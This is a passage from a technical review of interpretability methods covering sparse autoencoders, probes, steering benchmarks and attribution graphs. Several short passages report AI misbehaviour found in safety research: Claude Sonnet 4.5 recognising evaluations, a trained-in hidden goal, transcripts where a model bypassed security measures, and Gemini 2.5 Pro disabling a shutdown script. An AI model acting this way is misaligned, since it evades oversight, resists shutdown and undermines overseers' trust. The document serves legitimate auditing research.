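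Barez and colleagues illustrate absorption with a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature includes part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If two perpendicular features are each active at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. More training on the same objective will not remove this incentive. Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring because a feature can have a convincing label and still miss cases that the label covers. Researchers can detect it by comparing the feature with a probe for the same concept.

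**Differences between seeds.** Two SAEs with the same design and training data but different random starting weights can learn substantially different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features match. Common, clear features tend to recur, as the Arabic feature did when Bricken and colleagues repeated their work on a second model. Rare features, which are a main reason for training large dictionaries, are much less stable. The dictionaries differ partly because, when feature directions overlap heavily, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation with the same reconstruction error.

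### What later designs improved

Later designs have mostly fixed problems caused by the L1 penalty and by inefficient training. Gated SAEs reduce shrinkage by deciding separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold τ for each feature:

strength = score if score > τ, and 0 otherwise

In the worked example, a threshold of 0.75 would remove C and leave A at its full strength of 5. Batch top-k SAEs limit the number of active features across a whole batch of activations instead of for each one, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. According to Barez and colleagues, all three designs improved reconstruction for a given level of sparsity, and JumpReLU had the strongest reported results.

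Dead features have also become less common. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary go dead. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder with the decoder's weights and by training dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

Barez and colleagues still list splitting, absorption and instability between seeds among the systematic failures of SAEs, and they warn that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on practical tasks. Combining dictionaries from several seeds makes findings more robust, but multiplies the compute needed for training. Another approach they describe is to train the language model together with its SAE and keep the feature directions close to perpendicular, so that each activation has only one sparse description. The features can then be recovered more reliably, but the dictionary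 describes the altered language model, not the original.

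## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

Better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against the features an SAE learns. In 2025, several groups therefore compared SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported one such comparison in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a score from the activation x:

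score = w · x + b

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the offset b, and every number in the activation can contribute. The team compared this dense probe with sparse probes, which use the strengths z of only k SAE features:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

The team expected the dense probe to do well on prompts like those in its training data, and the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar ones. Harmful intent might be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. If the SAE had a feature for each, a probe limited to those features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

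They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them out of distribution on another 3,850 from different sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and harmless tasks built around harmful text. In training, some of the harmless tasks were to count the words in a harmful request. In the out-of-distribution test, some were to give synonyms for key words in such a request, and the jailbreaks were also new.

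Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The dense probe reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution test, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap with the dense probe.

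The limit on the number of features explains only part of this result. The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, and measured how much AUROC fell:

| Source of the reconstructions | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE after further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

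The reconstructions preserve almost everything a probe needs for familiar prompts, but lose some of what it needs for unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed or distorted the right ones. Their test also could not have shown SAEs doing much better than the dense probe, which was already almost perfect. The dense probe had also benefited from SAEs before the comparison. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts included questions. They then removed this and other accidental clues.

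Other tests of SAE probes had similar results. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets about as well as SAEs could. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues cite an exception, a study at Anthropic in which SAE features had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology, because taking each feature's highest value over the whole prompt picked up clues scattered through it.

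### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction v, the steering vector, to its activations:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. The group, which includes Potts, used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of public SAE features. For each concept, they collected 72 texts containing it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

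Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods in the comparison, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), the resulting direction is (3, −1). Its dot product with a new activation detects the concept, and adding it to the activation steers the model toward the concept.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the steered model respond to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

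overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gains nothing from forcing the concept into a response that ignores the instruction. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
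| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two SAE rows suggest that bad labels caused most of the poor detection. Each concept was the label of an SAE feature, but that feature often failed to detect it. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to find a better feature in the same dictionary, the score rose almost to the level of the best methods. Counting words gave almost the same score, so this detection test requires little understanding of the text.

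Better labels might not fix steering, because the features that detected concepts better steered slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE features. A direction may detect a concept well even though adding it has little effect on the output. Difference-in-means, a simple method, beat SAEs in only 59% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, while prompting was far ahead of both.

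### A reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs by relying on automatic labels. They replaced these with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Under their rule, a feature predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each pair of feature and tag as follows:

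match = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The factor c depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, c is about 111 for a tag on a tenth of the posts, so one false alarm counts as much as 111 misses. This weighting strongly favours features that activate almost only on posts with the tag. They also required some evidence that the feature influences the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs from each website and chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

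On several of the websites, the chosen features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. They were almost as good as prompting at getting the concept into the response, so most of the remaining gap came from worse fluency or instruction following. Randomly chosen features with their automatic labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench, which supports the view that the choice of feature and label made the difference. Requiring features to influence the output helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from matching features to tags.

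These results show that some SAE features steer well. They are weaker evidence that SAEs can compete as a general method, because the selection keeps the 50 best matches, whereas a user usually has a particular concept in mind. The LoRA scores used for comparison also come from AxBench's concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags, so LoRA might have too. The procedure also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

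### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Random networks are another useful comparison, besides simpler methods. If a method finds equally convincing explanations in a network with random weights, its explanations of a trained network are weak evidence about what training produced. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because it tested so many regions without correcting for their number that some passed by chance.

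The paper cites similar results for probes, circuit searches and SAEs, including readable SAE features in transformers with random weights. A random transformer's activations still carry information about which tokens are in the text it receives, so an SAE can find a readable feature for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about it. This may explain why, when Bricken and colleagues tried an SAE on a model with shuffled weights, the features that stopped making sense were mainly those for more than one token.

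The proposed remedy is a statistical test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights, apply the same method to each, and record the scores.
3. Count how many random copies score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21 (0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. For large models, researchers can use comparisons that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random.

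The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but not significantly better than the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. Probes that predicted where places are from their names passed in the last layers of Pythia-160M, but much of that information was already present before the first layer, where a probe explained about 45% of the variation in location.

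These results concern probes, which did better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests. They are a reason not to conclude from a probe's accuracy that the model has learned a concept of harm, though the probe is still useful as a detector wherever its information comes from.

Passing the test is also only weak evidence for an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and it recommends reporting all of them instead of only the one the method returned.

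Artificial data allows a more direct check, because researchers can decide in advance what the true features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of the four SAE designs they tested on such data recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may have a different structure, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. But the result confirms that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features behind them.

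### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all the practical tests above, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. But people can also look through an SAE's features to discover concepts they had not thought of. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) concludes that SAEs are powerful for this kind of discovery, but that a purpose-built dataset works better once researchers know what they want to study.

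One of its examples comes from a project on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The researchers found features that seemed to distinguish names the model had learned facts about from names it had not. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would normally say it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. The researchers had not used refusals to find the features, so this effect is good evidence that the features are more than a pattern in the text.

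Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a more deliberate test, in which they trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Because the right answer was known, the experiment could test understanding, which reconstruction error does not measure. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, but cautions that the investigators had a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had been used to train in the goal. Some of the successful approaches therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal in some other way.

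Developers still use SAEs for this purpose. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on a 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model), describes a pipeline that flags training transcripts in which a feature is unusually active. The pipeline found cases in which the model had bypassed security measures. In one transcript, a feature for guilt and shame was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

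### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used both SAE features and simpler steering vectors when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. The model had not misbehaved in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers wanted to know whether it would behave as well if it did not suspect a test.

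Anthropic first trained an SAE on the middle layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for features that had become more active over the later part of training (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*). On the 100 scenarios, the feature that increased most was one for fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text and for fiction also rose on tests of this kind. The same lists included features for colons in data files and for fragments of words, so people had to pick out the relevant ones. They chose four features this way and added six more by other means.

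They also made four vectors from contrastive pairs, which are two prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest. One was

v = activation after "The following is a fictional scenario." − activation after "The following is a real scenario."

The researchers then subtracted each of the 14 vectors in turn from the model's activations. Every vector made the model mention tests less often, and some also led to misconduct, in at most 8 or 9 of the 100 scenarios. Ten randomly chosen SAE features had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and caused no misconduct, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the results. In another test, which used scenarios about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero whichever vector the researchers subtracted.

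Google DeepMind states that the best method in this audit was a vector from a single contrastive pair. The comparison was loose because Anthropic adjusted the strengths by trial and error and scaled the two kinds of vector differently. In a separate set of longer conversations, the SAE feature for suspicious content and the contrastive vector for fictional versus real scenarios stood out. The safest reading is that a vector made from two short sentences worked at least as well as features from an SAE that took far more computation to train.

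The SAE showed which representations had grown stronger during training, which the contrastive pairs could not show. But the researchers hardly needed the SAE to suspect that the model recognised tests, because they could already read this in the model's outputs.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after the results on harmful requests. By December 2025 it had also given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, though other researchers still defend that goal. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which measure progress towards a larger aim. For example, a suitable proxy task for finding hidden goals in future AI systems is to find a goal that someone has deliberately trained into a current model.

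The team blames its slow progress in 2024 on the lack of such tasks. It had improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Label scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary dictionary in which most features stand for particular pairs of tokens, but a few unreadable features do most of the reconstruction. Its average label score would be excellent because the readable features far outnumber the others. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

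The team's other rule is to try the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. After they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

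A method can do well on a proxy task without achieving the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Testing on proxy tasks also favours questions that researchers already know how to ask, where SAEs have the least to offer. The team tries to allow for this by letting researchers explore freely for about two weeks before they look for a task that can confirm their findings.

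### Hand design or simpler learning

At first sight these results look like a reversal of the bitter lesson, since the method that used the most computation usually lost. But the methods that won were not much like the hand-built chess programs in Sutton's essay either:

| Method | What people supply | What computation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples with and without a property | The direction that best separates them |
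| Difference-in-means | The same kind of examples | The difference between the averages |
| Contrastive pair | Two prompts | The difference between their activations |
| Prompting | The name of a concept | The wording of the prompt, and everything the model learned in training |
| SAE | The assumption that few features are active at once, and later the choice of a feature | A dictionary of directions |

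SAEs mostly performed worse than simpler learned methods. With a probe or a difference-in-means vector, people choose the property and the data determine the direction. The contrastive pair is the closest to hand design because someone has to think of two good sentences, but even then nobody specifies how the model represents the property. Models are also starting to write the labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples for AxBench, and Wu and colleagues put the cost at less than $0.00006 per example, or less than one cent for 144 examples.

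An SAE also relies on human theory, even though it trains on unlabelled data. Its objective assumes that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at a time. If these assumptions are only roughly true, more computation will produce a better fit to an imperfect theory. A probe also assumes a direction, but it is trained to give what the researcher wants, correct answers about one property. How well the objective matched the task therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of computation. This fits the argument that the lack of a good score is the main obstacle to following Sutton's advice in interpretability.

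These comparisons do not help the case for manual circuit analysis, because none of them included a circuit traced by hand. Prompting gained the most from scale. Its average steering score in AxBench rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the scores for SAE features and difference-in-means hardly changed. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but Sutton would predict this difference, because larger models follow instructions better and prompting therefore improves without further research. But prompting does not show how the model produces the response.

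## Attribution graphs and the human work they still need

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of features but does not show how some features lead to others. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method for linking learned features into circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output. Building the graph is almost entirely automated, but people still do most of the work of interpreting it.

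### Transcoders

SAE features are hard to use for tracing a circuit through an MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each of which applies its own non-linear function. To see how a feature before the MLP affects one after it, a researcher has to follow the effect through all those neurons.

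A transcoder avoids this problem because it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce an activation. The transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, and only a few are active at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

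a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ lists the strengths of the features that read from it. ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output at that layer, and the matrix W_k→ℓ contains the directions that features from layer k write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, summed over all layers, and penalizes using many features.

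Letting each feature write to several layers makes the graphs simpler. Models often amplify the same signal in one layer after another, and separate transcoders for each layer learn a new feature for every repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. However, the cross-layer graph also leaves out an interaction that may be real. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other.

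### The replacement model

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

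Larger transcoders matched the original model more often, but larger models are harder to imitate. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, while the largest for the research model had 10 million features and an error of 11.5%.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 takes 210 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate 3,844 hours for 5 million features. Researchers need to train the transcoder only once per model and can then make graphs for as many prompts as they like.

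### From a prompt to a graph

A replacement model that disagrees with the original on half the test prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record which transcoder features are active.
2. At every layer and token position, add an error node containing the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation.
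3. Freeze the attention patterns, so that every head attends to the same positions as in the original run. Freeze the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream as well.
4. Work backwards from the output and calculate how much each feature, error node and input token contributed to each later feature and to the output.

The corrected model is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models reach it in the same way.

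Freezing makes the arithmetic simple, because the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of the source's contributions to the target along all direct routes, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. The invented numbers below are the weights of the edges into a feature that promotes the word "Austin" and has a threshold of 2.5.

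| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge | Share of input, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 3 | 0.8 | +2.4 | 48% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 0.9 | +1.8 | 36% |
| Error node | – | – | +0.6 | 12% |
| Feature for another state | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 4% |

The "Austin" feature's score is 4.6, above its threshold, so the feature is active at that strength. Without the Texas feature, whose edge is 2.4, the score would be 2.2, below the threshold, and the activation would drop by the full 4.6 to 0. The edges are exact for the original run, but they predict the effect of a change less well when the change pushes a feature across its threshold.

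Error nodes have no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past them. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the answer, "telephone", came from the words of the prompt through chains of features, and the rest started at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the prompt.

### Pruning and grouping

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and the full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. An algorithm therefore keeps only the parts with the most influence on the output. It first turns the edges into each node into shares, as in the last column of the table, and then multiplies the shares along each path. Suppose a Dallas feature supplied 50% of the input to the Texas feature, and the "Austin" feature supplied 60% of the input to the output. The path from Dallas through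 both features would have a strength of 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.6, or about 14%. If A is the matrix of all shares and I is the identity matrix, the total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose this threshold by hand. In one graph for an acronym, raising it to 95% increased the number of nodes kept from 55 to 236. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

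People then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. They also group features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped these three because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. The differences between them might matter on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping with clustering algorithms, but found none that could produce all the groups they needed.

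### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route and shortcuts in the graph. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. These two branches meet at features that promote "Austin".

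To test the two-step account, the researchers intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself rather than in the replacement model. They had fixed the feature labels and groups before seeing the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

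The strongest test swapped the state:

1. The researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and found the features for California.
2. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features.
3. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The prompt does not refer to California, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer, so the result is good evidence that the model looks up a capital from an internal representation of the state. The experiment uses the same logic as activation patching, but researchers can say what they are replacing, which was difficult with whole attention heads. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

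### Rhymes and sums

The study of rhyme gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the transcoder had missed the planning.

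For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model output 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the result was 91.

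The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The researchers found this use of addition by looking through texts that activated the feature, so they didn't have to guess in advance that citations involve it.

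### What computation supplies and what people do

| Stage | Computation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Trains the transcoder | Choose its design and how many features should be active |
| Graph | Finds the active features, calculates the edges and prunes them | Choose the prompt, the output token to explain and the pruning threshold |
| Interpretation | Collects texts that activate each feature and can draft labels | Correct or write the labels, group the features and describe the mechanism |
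| Testing | Runs the interventions | Choose the features, layers and strengths, and judge whether the results fit |

The first two stages fit Sutton's argument well, since more computation gives more features and better imitation of the model. The last two are close to manual circuit analysis. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. That is far less than the months spent on Chinchilla, but the Chinchilla account covered a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt.

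Generalising from one graph takes more work, because a pruned graph can omit features that were active on the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledged that the published examples are successful cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

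Human judgement is also an unreliable standard for judging automated labels. Ameisen and colleagues generally trusted their own labels more than automatic ones, but addition was a rare case where they could check their own labels. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly when each feature was active, and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken the feature for adding 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect errors to be worse for features connected with refusing requests, where nobody can list every case.

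### Tests of faithfulness

Because a graph describes the corrected replacement model, each edge is a hypothesis about the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs for 20 prompts by disabling one feature at a time and measuring how much later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graphs was 0.72. The graphs are thus a useful but far from perfect guide to which features affect which others.

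Another test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer, so long chains of influence are less trustworthy than short ones.

A larger dictionary did not solve this problem. It improved reconstruction and the features' automated interpretability scores, but the directions of the changes matched slightly less well, and the errors in their size grew. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors contribute to the errors in size. For the bitter-lesson argument, the worse match is an important exception to the otherwise favourable results of scaling. Training rewards a transcoder for producing the right outputs, and more computation can improve those outputs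 without making the mechanism more like the original model's.

The interventions in the case studies are also weaker evidence than they may appear. The usual technique sets the MLP outputs to chosen values up to a certain layer and lets the model run normally after that. Direct effects on features up to that layer must agree with the graph, because they follow from the same weights that produced it. Only the indirect effects and the final output can differ from what the graph predicts. The researchers also typically used the range of layers that produced the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative values instead of zero. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is still convincing because it confirms a specific prediction about the output.

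### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention patterns leaves a large part of the model unexplained. A graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position, which is the interesting question for an induction head. Ameisen and colleagues use a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It does not show that the head attended to "Sally" because the token before it was "Aunt", a mechanism researchers had worked out by hand in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be considered a step backwards in this case.

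Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph leads from the answer "B" back to the label of option B but doesn't show how the model recognised the right year. The manual study of Chinchilla had also explained little beyond the last steps. The team studying Haiku investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but still had to guess at parts of the mechanism.

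In some graphs, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this one matter a lot for safety, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

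An attribution graph includes only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin", and they had to think of that comparison themselves, as with the contrast prompts in manual circuit analysis.

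The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. People therefore have more grouping to do when the transcoder is larger.

### Work on attention after the 2025 papers

Anthropic's researchers have since examined some of the attention mechanisms that the graphs omit. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a preliminary report, describes 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. It fell because features for harm, which affected the attention heads' keys, interacted with a refusal feature, which affected their queries, and together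 they reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

This is a clear causal result about a safety-relevant behaviour, and it involves the kind of mechanism that a graph with frozen attention cannot explain. But the study covered only one behaviour, and it used a dataset and a list of competing explanations that people had prepared for it. The result shows that learned features can make manual analysis more informative, and gives less reason to think they make it unnecessary.

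### Open tools and automated reading

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows. The library uses already-trained transcoders to calculate a graph, displays it for users to annotate, and lets them test their ideas by changing features. Users can explore the graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. These tools make graphs available to people who could not afford to train a transcoder, but they still have to annotate the graphs themselves.

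Automating the reading is harder, partly because features that look alike can do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features in the same model that are active on the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

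The difference became visible when the researchers looked at which later features each one affects. Raw weights are a poor guide, because features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers therefore used a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced, which adjusts the weight by how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = raw weight × mean(a_s × a_t) / mean(a_t)

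Here a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and target features, and the means are taken over a large body of text. The feature that had no effect on the grass question connected mainly to features for computer colour codes, so the researchers ran a new test in which they asked for the code for green. Suppressing the feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

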